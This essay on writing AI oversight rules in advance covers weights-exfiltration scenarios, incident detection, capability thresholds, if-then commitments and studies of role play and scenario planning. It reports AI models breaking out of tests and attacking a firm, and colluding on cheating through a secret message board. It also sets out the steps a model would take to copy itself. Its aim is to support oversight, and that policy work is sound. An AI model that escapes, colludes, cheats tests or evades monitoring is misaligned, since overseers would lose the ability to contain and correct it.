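# Using hypothetical future AI systems to set oversight requirements in advance

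## What it means to set oversight rules for an AI system that does not yet exist

Most rules for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that people already have. But a company, a regulator or an army sometimes describes a system that nobody has built, works out what could go wrong with it, and decides in advance what people must do if it is built. A *hypothetical system* of this kind has stated abilities and a stated setting, and did not exist when it was described. The goal is to set an *oversight requirement*, which is a duty to test a system, monitor it while it runs, protect it from theft, limit its use or report on it. The duty must be specific enough for someone to check whether it was met, such as "report a theft of the model to the ministry within 24 hours" rather than "take AI risk seriously".

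Legislators already set oversight rules with future AI systems in mind. "Loss of control" is the usual name for a situation in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the idea appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All three texts existed by November 2025, eight months before the event that observers called the first real instance. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that models OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked another firm.

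### From an imagined system to a written duty

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine that a company has trained a model but not released it, and that the model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They argue that this scenario is enough to work out who would detect the escape if it happened today, which agency would be responsible for dealing with it, and what legal powers could stop it.

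*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presented a longer version of nearly the same scenario two years earlier. Its method has five steps: name a threat, describe a scenario, list ways to detect the threat, list ways to prevent or respond to it, and look for gaps. To turn a gap into a rule, someone must also write the duty, decide what triggers it, and plan when to review it.

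Wasil and colleagues imagine an AI model that makes research at its company ten times faster, up from two to three times faster with the previous generation. Tests show that the new model can recognise when it is being tested and can find flaws in the software that contains it. The safety staff fear that it may soon hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data centre. The company badly wants to stay ahead of its rivals, officials have heard of the danger but rank it low, and worried employees do not know whom to call.

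In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) complained that writers of military scenarios usually began with a crisis the customer had chosen. DeWeerd wanted the crisis to grow out of a carefully built background instead. In a scenario about an AI system escaping, a writer who begins with the escape will assume an open network connection, while one who begins with how companies house their unreleased models has to find out whether there is one.

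A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and the software that runs them. To set itself up elsewhere, it must gain access to that file, find a connection that can transmit it, open or hijack an account with a cloud provider, pay, and get the copy running. The copying alone injures nobody, but the company can no longer switch off the copy, whatever it does next. Listing the steps on this path to harm is useful because a safeguard at any one step can block it, and different people control different steps.

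If anyone noticed the file leaving, it would probably be the developer, since it leaves from the developer's machines. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little checking by outsiders. The cloud provider would see a new customer with a heavy workload, which it would welcome. A government would know only if somebody told it. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose, among other things, regular interviews with employees, inspectors stationed inside AI companies as they are in nuclear plants, and a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency.

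Two events in 2026 bear on the question, although neither involved self-copying. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's staff went weeks without noticing that models under test had begun to collude on cheating through a secret internal message board. In July, the victim of an attack by OpenAI's models raised the alarm. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, went to the local police before it knew that those models were responsible, Booth reports. So the developer, which is best placed to see such an event start, can miss it, and a victim that notices the event may not know what caused it.

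A model's escape is a break-in, possibly a crime, and may also be a matter of national security, so several agencies could claim responsibility for it or leave it to one another. Wasil and colleagues noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report listed no AI-related risks, and they called for a clearer division of responsibilities. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, which takes little effort.

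Mengesha and colleagues list three laws that require companies to report incidents: Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. These laws are not enough on their own, because a report helps only if the office that receives it can trace the source, contain the damage and repair it. Mengesha and colleagues object that nobody has specified how this response would work.

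Mengesha and colleagues give two examples of legal powers that could stop the system, access to the cloud providers and the authority to order a shutdown. An agency would need the first to find the right machines and the second to turn them off. It could do this more easily if the computers were on its own government's territory. It would also need to act quickly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once a system has gained control of significant resources.

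Drafters can write the duty itself only at this stage. An invented example might read: *the developer must log every transfer out of the machines that hold an unreleased model's weights, and must report any transfer it cannot explain to the national cybersecurity agency within 24 hours.* The log would let the developer notice such a transfer, the agency would be responsible for handling it, and the deadline would leave time to use whatever powers exist. The state would have a companion duty to give the agency those powers. The rule could instead require the developer to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given setting.

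Logging and investigating cost money, so rule-makers often avoid imposing them on weak models by tying them to a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, described in advance, that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. For the self-copying model, the threshold might be success in one out of ten attempts to copy itself between machines in a sealed test. A company makes an *if-then commitment* when it promises to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches such a level. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this promise is attractive because it settles who will act and how without requiring anyone to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

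An incident can also be a trigger, but in July 2025 Somani and colleagues found that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response.

Rules written for an imagined AI system become outdated as real systems appear. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US government's National Planning Scenarios as a warning. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s, concerned terrorism, and the set continued to shape the government's list of desired capabilities long after the threats had changed. The remedy is to agree in advance on *signposts*, conditions that require the rules to be reviewed. For the logging rule, a signpost might be the first model small enough to leave unnoticed in ordinary network traffic.

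### Three forms and what comes out of them

People go through these steps in different ways, and the clearest difference lies in what they have in hand at the end.

In a *tabletop exercise*, people in assigned roles discuss an unfolding fictional event with a facilitator. It becomes a *wargame* when the players' decisions change what happens next, under rules or an umpire. Both mostly produce a record of what people wanted to know and wished they had. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts the notes from its AI exercises into key issues, missing capabilities, and "playbooks" that someone should write. A group that played through the self-copying case might discover that no one knew whom to call at the cloud provider on a Sunday, which is valuable to learn but isn't yet a rule.

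In a *scenario walkthrough*, which needs no players, an analyst checks step by step who would detect the described event, who would decide and who would act under present rules. The result is a list of gaps, such as an agency with no power to order a shutdown. Wasil and colleagues wrote one such walkthrough, and Mengesha and colleagues turned the idea into a grid that rates many government capabilities against many scenarios.

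Unlike a list of gaps, a capability threshold directly produces a requirement, or at least the condition that triggers one. This exposes it to failures that a list of gaps mostly avoids, because the threshold may be set at the wrong level or nobody may be able to tell whether a model has crossed it.

Exercises, walkthroughs and thresholds often build on one another. An exercise reveals a concern, a walkthrough identifies the missing oversight power behind it, and a threshold sets when the new duty begins.

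### Where the method comes from

The wargame is the oldest of these forms. In 1824 a Prussian officer, Georg von Reisswitz, showed his king a game in which players wrote orders for troops on a map and an umpire decided how the troops would carry them out. The king ordered a set for every regiment. Written scenarios came much later. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, trace scenario analysis to Herman Kahn in the 1960s at RAND, an American research organisation with long military ties. Exercises that RAND ran for the US Air Force after the Cold War show most clearly the move from imagining a crisis to asking what to require beforehand. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, took more than 200 officials, officers, analysts and journalists through four series of exercises on the spread of nuclear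 weapons. Each group advised an imaginary president on the day of the crisis, then on the day after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and finally on "the day before", months or years earlier, when policy could still prevent or soften the crisis. The researchers rejected a two-sided game, partly because games that ran differently would have been hard to compare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later use of the same method for an imagined information-warfare crisis, and Smith and colleagues patterned their AI exercises on it.

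### Five ways a requirement can turn out

Judging whether this approach works means looking back at requirements written earlier and checking what has happened since. Five verdicts cover the possible results. The examples in the table are all invented and come from the self-copying case.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Somebody stated the requirement in advance, it was in force when the case arose, and the case showed the need for it | The log shows weights leaving, and engineers cut the connection |
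| Right but not acted on | Somebody identified the need in advance, but nobody had met it when the case arose | An adviser proposed the log years ago; a model escapes from a company that keeps none |
| Unneeded | The hazard did not appear, or proved much smaller than the authors assumed | Such models turn out to run only on the developer's own special hardware |
| Missed | Events showed the need for a requirement that nobody had stated | The model stays put and does its damage through customers' accounts, which no rule covers |
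| Unworkable | Nobody could measure or meet the requirement when its time came | The rule demands proof that a model cannot copy itself, and no test can supply it |

Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. British pandemic planning is a fair example of "missed". Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues recount that the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. They also describe a problem close to "unworkable", writing that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one of the companies' published thresholds.

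In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues asked for a staffed hotline and for response plans with triggers. Two years later, Hugging Face took its problem to the local police, and Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, contrasted the strict rules for experiments on dangerous viruses with the absence of such rules for escaping AI agents. This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the 2024 proposals were right and not acted on, since Hugging Face might have called the police even if a more suitable hotline existed.

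Scores should apply to single requirements in documents dated before the event. Whole scenarios are too broad to score because every scenario gets some details wrong, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge of their own. Whole documents are little better. Their paper makes ten recommendations, which could earn different verdicts, and some could earn none. Anyone can check whether a hotline exists, but "invest more resources" in briefings and training is too vague to count as a requirement. The date matters because a rule added after an accident shows no foresight. Even a shrewd proposal cannot be scored "right" if nobody adopted it, because that verdict applies only to requirements that were in force.

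### Why the score can mislead

If the logging rule had been in force for five years and no model had copied itself anywhere, that outcome alone would not show whether the rule had been needed. The rule may have been unnecessary, or it may have worked because developers who had to log every transfer also closed the connections they could not account for.

Evidence can sometimes show whether the rule was right or unneeded. The log may contain escape attempts that engineers blocked. Companies not covered by the rule may have had escapes while covered companies had none. Researchers can also remove the safeguard in a sealed test and see what the model does. If nobody has looked for such evidence, calling the rule either right or unneeded is a guess.

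The other difficulty is that failures are better documented than successes. Hugging Face announced the July attack on the 16th, OpenAI disclosed its part on the 21st, and reporters added further details. A developer whose staff notice an odd transfer and stop it within the hour has little reason to publish anything. So cases of "missed" and "right but not acted on" will be easier to find than cases of "right", which makes planning in advance look worse than it is.

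There is also some bias in the other direction, because a pointless rule that only wastes time seldom leads to an official inquiry. The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody knows how large they are. So if a search found eight requirements that planners had missed and two that they had got right, that would not show that foresight fails four times in five.

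## The arguments for and against deciding in advance

The best-known argument for acting early comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. He argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Those harms can now be measured, but it has become hard to change how people build and use cars.

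Only half of this dilemma favours early rules. Collingridge thought attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging closely with the rest of his work. His other remedies include keeping several technical options open, and choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how much it would cost to correct a mistake. On this advice, a regulator unsure about self-copying models should prefer a logging duty, which it can drop next year, to a large new licensing agency.

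Croy objects that even this takes some foresight. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have said what monitoring air pollution would cost or how much damage it would prevent. Croy's answer is that some effects are easier to predict than others. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. A model that copies itself to rented computers is more like the electric car, because security staff already know about stolen files and hijacked accounts. The effects of a model whose abilities resembled nothing people had dealt with before would be as hard to forecast as those of the car in 1908.

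### Time to build, and money at stake

One argument for deciding in advance is that safeguards can take longer to build than a dangerous ability takes to appear. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, makes this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The paper's main example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the commitment should apply once a model would give a college-educated person without deep expertise a better than one-in-ten chance of success, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. Under the proposed commitment, the company could then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and would have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal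 them. If the company could not do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

Both safeguards take time to build. When Karnofsky wrote, users could still get around models' refusals, and nobody could promise a fix by any given date. Good security needs many separate practices, and a failure in one can undermine the rest. A company that started work on the day its model crossed the threshold would have a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed. Committing in advance helps the company plan, because if it expects the ability in three years, it knows what its security team must finish by then.

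Karnofsky calls the commitment an appealing compromise because nobody has to forecast when a trigger will be met. Those who expect the ability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to need little more than testing. Karnofsky's follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), lists six abilities that could deserve such commitments.

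Another argument for deciding in advance is that a company loses no sales by promising to hold back a model that does not yet exist. Once the model is finished, every week of delay costs revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, and the people deciding whether it has crossed the agreed threshold are the people who would lose out. But the company can still break its promise when keeping it would mean losing money, so an early agreement is worth much more if somebody else can later enforce it. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and wants regulation in the long run. The paper even suggests that early promises could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a rival without such safeguards came close to building a more capable model.

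### Objections and replies

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, observed in a 1987 essay on war games that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Anyone who writes requirements for imagined systems will leave some out, and cannot know which. The Conversable Economist blog post *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020) quotes the passage at length, and shows that Schelling was defending war games. An analyst working alone can use only their own imagination, whereas in a game the other players make moves that the analyst would not have thought of. This helps, though all the players may still overlook the same possibility.

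Karnofsky responds instead that many threats call for the same safeguards. Strong security for model weights, for example, would plausibly help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. If he is right, Schelling's point is a strong objection to a long list of duties that each fit one scenario, but a much weaker one to a few general duties.

A vivid story can also draw attention away from more likely ones. Psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more probable, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that governments tend to react to whichever risk is currently salient. They propose using a grid to choose scenarios. For each class of threat, such as loss of control or AI-assisted cyberattacks, planners fix three either-or questions in advance, for example whether anyone intended the harm. They then write a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers, including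 the less dramatic ones. The grid lets outsiders see where some of the bias came in, but it does not remove it. Planners still have to choose the questions, and when several scenarios fit one combination, they take a more severe one. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their own set of scenarios leans towards futures in which AI progress takes off.

Rules set early can become hard to change, even when they are wrong. Genus and Stirling recount that a single scientist dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and that this scientist's findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists other drawbacks of premature rules for AI: paperwork that large firms can afford but start-ups cannot, barriers to open-source development, and research that never begins.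 These drawbacks are easy to underrate because nobody can count inventions that were never pursued.

Karnofsky (2024) replies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI* that the first commitments should be prototypes, released early and then revised, much as the industry treats its products. Companies would try them out and learn which tests and safeguards are practical, and lawmakers would then write rules based on what worked, perhaps after two years. But a company that can easily revise its promise can also weaken it just when it becomes hard to keep, and preventing that was a large part of the reason for promising early. One compromise is to fix the duty to have a safeguard and let an outside body revise the test and the exact level.

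Thresholds can lead to disputes about whether a model has crossed them. Mengesha and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action. Sarma and colleagues are also wary of "trip wires", because AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted tests designed to stay hard for years without any single milestone dramatically changing policy. They would rather use such indicators to guide continuing assessment than to trigger responses agreed in advance.

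The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar facts. It imagines promises that someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met these conditions, and that companies should act as if they had made the promises. The milestones that Sarma and colleagues mention don't seem to count against written commitments, since for the most part nobody had promised to do anything when AI reached them.

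A written threshold can still fail if no test shows clearly whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had this problem when it could not rule out that a model had crossed one of its own thresholds, and Karnofsky accepts that ruling this out completely will probably never be possible. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with a model's help. No one can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well might or might not be. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which would require safeguards once tests suggest that a model is close to having the ability. Showing that a model is close to a threshold takes less evidence than showing that it has crossed it, but a buffer means that some harmless models will carry expensive safeguards.

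### When preparing early pays

A common shortcut through these arguments is that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much, so it is best to prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that, taken to extremes, this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. A simple calculation is more demanding. Preparing early pays if

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the capability arrives, *q* is the chance that the requirement fits the need if it does, *L* is the loss that a fitting requirement would avoid, and *c* is the cost of preparing. Take invented values of p = 0.3, L = 100 and c = 10. If q is 0.5, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than the cost. If q is 0.3, the benefit is only 9 and preparing loses money on average. The break-even point is a q of one in three.

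Several of the arguments above amount to claims about these numbers. L should include only the loss that starting late could not prevent. If a hurried response would prevent 60 of the 100, then L is 40, the expected benefit at q = 0.5 falls to 6, and waiting is better. The case for early action therefore depends heavily on how long safeguards take to build.

A rule's expected cost is higher if the rule becomes hard to repeal. Suppose a rule that turns out to be useless can't be repealed and costs another 10. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the rule has an 85% chance of being useless, so its expected cost rises from 10 to 18.5, which is more than the benefit of 15. If the regulator can repeal the rule for almost nothing, the expected cost stays close to 10 and the benefit still exceeds it. This is Collingridge's point about decisions that are easy to correct.

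p is hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues reviewed methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116.

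The review found many weaknesses in AI forecasting. Nobody had a track record of predicting AGI, because it had not arrived when the review was written, and in an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. The tests that forecasters use to track progress become less useful as models improve. On one covering 57 subjects, the best-known models' scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to those of human experts. Single teams or individuals typically build the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. The review is also limited because it is not systematic, language models drafted most of its text, and it covers forecasts much more than scenarios.

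### Requirements that serve many futures

If p is so uncertain, one answer is to rely on it less. This is the approach of *decision making under deep uncertainty*, a field for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible futures are. In *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), Marchau, Walker and colleagues argue that decision-makers have good reason to trust their foresight less than they used to. In *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (2011), Walker describes a shift from "predict and act" to "monitor and adapt".

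Under "predict, then act", planners estimate how likely and how harmful each risk is, rank the risks, and prepare for those at the top. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment works roughly like this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. Such a list can easily omit a danger that is new and hard to quantify, however bad it would be.

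Under "monitor and adapt", planners look for measures that would work tolerably well in many different futures, watch for agreed signposts, and change course when they appear. In one version, *robust decision making*, analysts test a proposed policy against a large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and amend it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a combination of scenarios and risk analysis, partly because a few hand-picked scenarios can look arbitrary.

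Under the formula, a requirement is easier to justify if it helps in many scenarios. Suppose there are eight scenarios, each with a 5% chance of happening, and L is still 100 and c is still 10. A requirement that helps in only one of them has an expected benefit of at most 5, even if it fits that scenario perfectly, which is less than c. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. With a q of 0.5, a requirement that helps in all eight therefore has an expected benefit of about 17, which is more than c even though each scenario is unlikely. Protecting model weights is a plausible example, since it would hinder a foreign spy, a dishonest employee and a model trying to copy itself.

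The 34% figure assumes that the eight scenarios are independent. If they all need AI progress to stay fast, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the true figure could be much closer to 5%.

Measures that help in many scenarios can also be weaker in each. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, against their set of scenarios. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the selection rules they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. They treat these rankings as tentative, which is appropriate given so few ratings. Still, the pilot illustrates how a measure can be useful in almost every scenario but rarely decisive,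 in which case its L is small.

None of this gives a value for q. The five research priorities that Sarma and colleagues set out would improve forecasts, tests and monitoring, but they do not include checking whether past requirements fitted the events they were meant for. That check would provide the most direct evidence on q. Verdicts of "right" suggest a higher q, as "right but not acted on" usually does, while "unworkable" suggests a lower one. "Unneeded" is better evidence about p or L, and "missed" means there was no requirement to score. In the example above, even a rough count would be enough to decide, since a record of one in two would justify the spending but one in five would not.

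## Controlled experiments on role play, scenarios and imagined failure

Case records are the most direct evidence on q, the chance that a requirement fits the need when it arises. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether people foresee more when they act a situation out, describe it in detail or imagine that it has already gone wrong. Tabletop exercises, scenarios and risk reviews are all based on the assumption that they do. Researchers have tested these techniques by comparing people who used them with people who did not, or by questioning the same people before and after.

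### Acting out a conflict

When New Zealand's government split up its electricity generator in the 1990s, one of the resulting companies, Contact Energy, wanted to know how its competitors would behave, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They acted so differently in the game from how they believed companies would act that they ignored the result. A manager later admitted that the exercise "had already foretold the future". *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes this case and then tests whether role play can predict real decisions more generally.

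Green used six real conflicts. In one, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. Groups of five, mostly university students, played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read about their roles, then about the dispute, and then negotiated, typically for 45 minutes to an hour. At the end they matched their agreement to one of three listed options, and Green counted that choice as the group's forecast. Other students and a number of game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic decisions, read the same material and picked the option they thought most likely, without role-playing.

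Averaged over the six conflicts, the role-players were right in 64% of 158 forecasts, the game theorists in 37% of 99, and the students working without role play in 28% of 207. Random picks would have scored 27%.

Two commentaries, one by Erev and colleagues and one by Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. In response, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had written about: a takeover battle, a grievance over one employee's pay grade, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria came close to war over water. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict in the enlarged set.

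| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's choice of new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
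| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people expect this pattern. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague, J. Scott Armstrong, asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the scores. The median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing novices.

Green left out one of the original six conflicts, the only one in which game theorists had forecast more accurately than role-players, by 84% to 76%. It concerned a drug company's board deciding what to do about one of its products, with nobody playing the consumers. Both methods predicted the board's decision well. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, had excluded the case because the board had no other party to interact with. That is a fair reason, but Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had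 supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts from earlier experiments. The case also resembles many oversight questions, in which one company decides whether to release a product and the people it might harm take no part in the decision.

Hindsight may also have affected the results. For six of the eight conflicts, researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict had ended, so they could have written the list to favour what happened. In the other two, role-players still beat game theorists, by 60% to 29% in the football dispute and by 82% to 50% in the nursing dispute, so hindsight probably does not explain the whole gap.

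The experiments also did not fully test game theory. In the first study, Green wrote to 558 addresses and received forecasts from 21 game theorists. They were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and apparently did not build formal models. The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) reports a different objection from Bolton, another commentator, who argued that designing a good role play itself requires some game theory. Green replied to the critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), standing by the conclusion but saying that a repeat by advocates of game theory would be valuable. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and nearly all the data come from Green, Armstrong and their collaborators.

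Taken at face value, the results suggest that a tabletop exercise is worth repeating with several groups. A single role play was wrong almost four times in ten, but the most common outcome across several groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts. Repetition also adds little to the cost of preparation. Green estimated that writing the description takes about 40 hours, and that each role play then costs about as much as one hour of an expert's time. Careful casting seems to matter less. In the steel company case, groups that had "natural leaders" as chairman and numerate students in the financial and planning roles got five out of eight right, while groups with randomly assigned roles got five out of nine.

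### Thinking about the other side

Expertise on its own did little to improve forecasts. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing.

*Role Thinking* tested the familiar advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. 27 naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, and 103 second-year students considered how each party would see the situation in nine conflicts, and then predicted what the parties would decide. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time, so the benefit of role play seems to come from players having to respond to each other's moves.

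In a scenario walkthrough, an analyst who works alone can check whether an agency has the legal power to order a shutdown. But predicting that the company would comply, or that the agency would dare to use the power, is role thinking and may be little better than guessing. Lone analysts may do better by working systematically from similar past cases. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who used such "structured analogies" were right 45% of the time.

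### When detail makes a story seem likelier

A role play predicts what people will decide once a crisis has begun, but a planner also needs to know how likely the crisis is. Scenarios can distort this estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *conjunction fallacy* for the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts. This is a logical error, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will escape from its developer in the next five years, and a 20% chance that an escape, if it happens, will be caused by an engineer's careless network setting. The chance of the whole story is then 2%. Yet it may seem more likely than an escape of any kind, because it explains how the escape could happen.

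Philip Tetlock found a related problem in a project that collected experts' political and economic forecasts over almost 20 years. Collins describes the project's work on scenarios in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up. On this simple question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the possible futures into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The experts' probabilities for these branches added up to 1.58 on average.

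The effect was largest among the people Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They were usually better forecasters than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. But the probabilities the foxes gave to the branches added up to 2.09, and even after they adjusted them to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. This is likely because foxes can see how each branch might come about, and so give each some weight.

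An error of this size could reverse a decision about whether to prepare. In the earlier invented example, with p = 0.3, q = 0.3 and L = 100, the expected benefit of preparing was 9, which was less than the cost of 10. If writing out scenarios inflated p by the same 58%, to about 0.47, the expected benefit would appear to be about 14, and the planners would go ahead with a measure that loses money on average.

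The eight-part grid that Mengesha and colleagues proposed for choosing scenarios involves the same kind of branching. Planners can use it to look for missing legal powers without assigning probabilities. If they do want probabilities, Tetlock's result suggests writing down an overall estimate before starting on the branches.

### How scenarios change experts' advice

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied people whose advice would be used in real plans. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners. Before seeing any scenario, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they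 were.

The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar in each group. The groups watched a video about their scenario and discussed it. Each member divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three of them as wasteful. The experts then answered the original questions again, spent the afternoon comparing all the scenarios, and answered the questions a third time.

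Between the first questionnaire and the last, experts changed either their advice or their confidence in 189 of 343 judgements (55%) at a state transport department and 198 of 285 (69%) at a seaport. Yet average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. In earlier experiments, business students became less certain of their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology students became more certain than a control group.

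The direction of the changes matters more for oversight. Experts became more favourable to an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they were given, and less favourable if it did not. Because the scenarios were assigned at random, chance influenced their advice. An exercise with a single scenario about a model escaping will probably make participants more supportive of logging rules, whether or not escape is the most serious danger. After seeing several scenarios, however, the experts preferred more flexible ways of making particular investments, as Collingridge would have advised.

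These workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some of the changes may therefore have come from spending a day with well-informed colleagues. Nobody can yet say whether the new advice was better than the old, since the investments have to serve the region for 30 years.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes another technique, the *premortem*, in which a team assumes that the project it is planning has just failed and comes up with plausible reasons why. This makes it easier for people with doubts to speak up. A team drafting the logging rule might imagine that the rule has been in force for two years and a model has escaped anyway, and ask how that happened.

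Klein cites 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on imagining that an event has already occurred. Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes a popular summary of this research, according to which the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the premortem, makes the more modest claim that the method can help people generate more reasons why a plan might fail.

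The modest claim is safer, because producing more reasons doesn't necessarily mean producing more correct ones. An experimenter can count reasons the same day, but has to wait for the outcome and establish its cause to learn which were correct. Suppose one team lists ten ways the logging rule could fail, and four later turn out to matter. Another team lists thirteen, which is 30% more, but only the same four matter. If each team had turned every reason into a duty, the first would have written six unneeded duties and the second nine.

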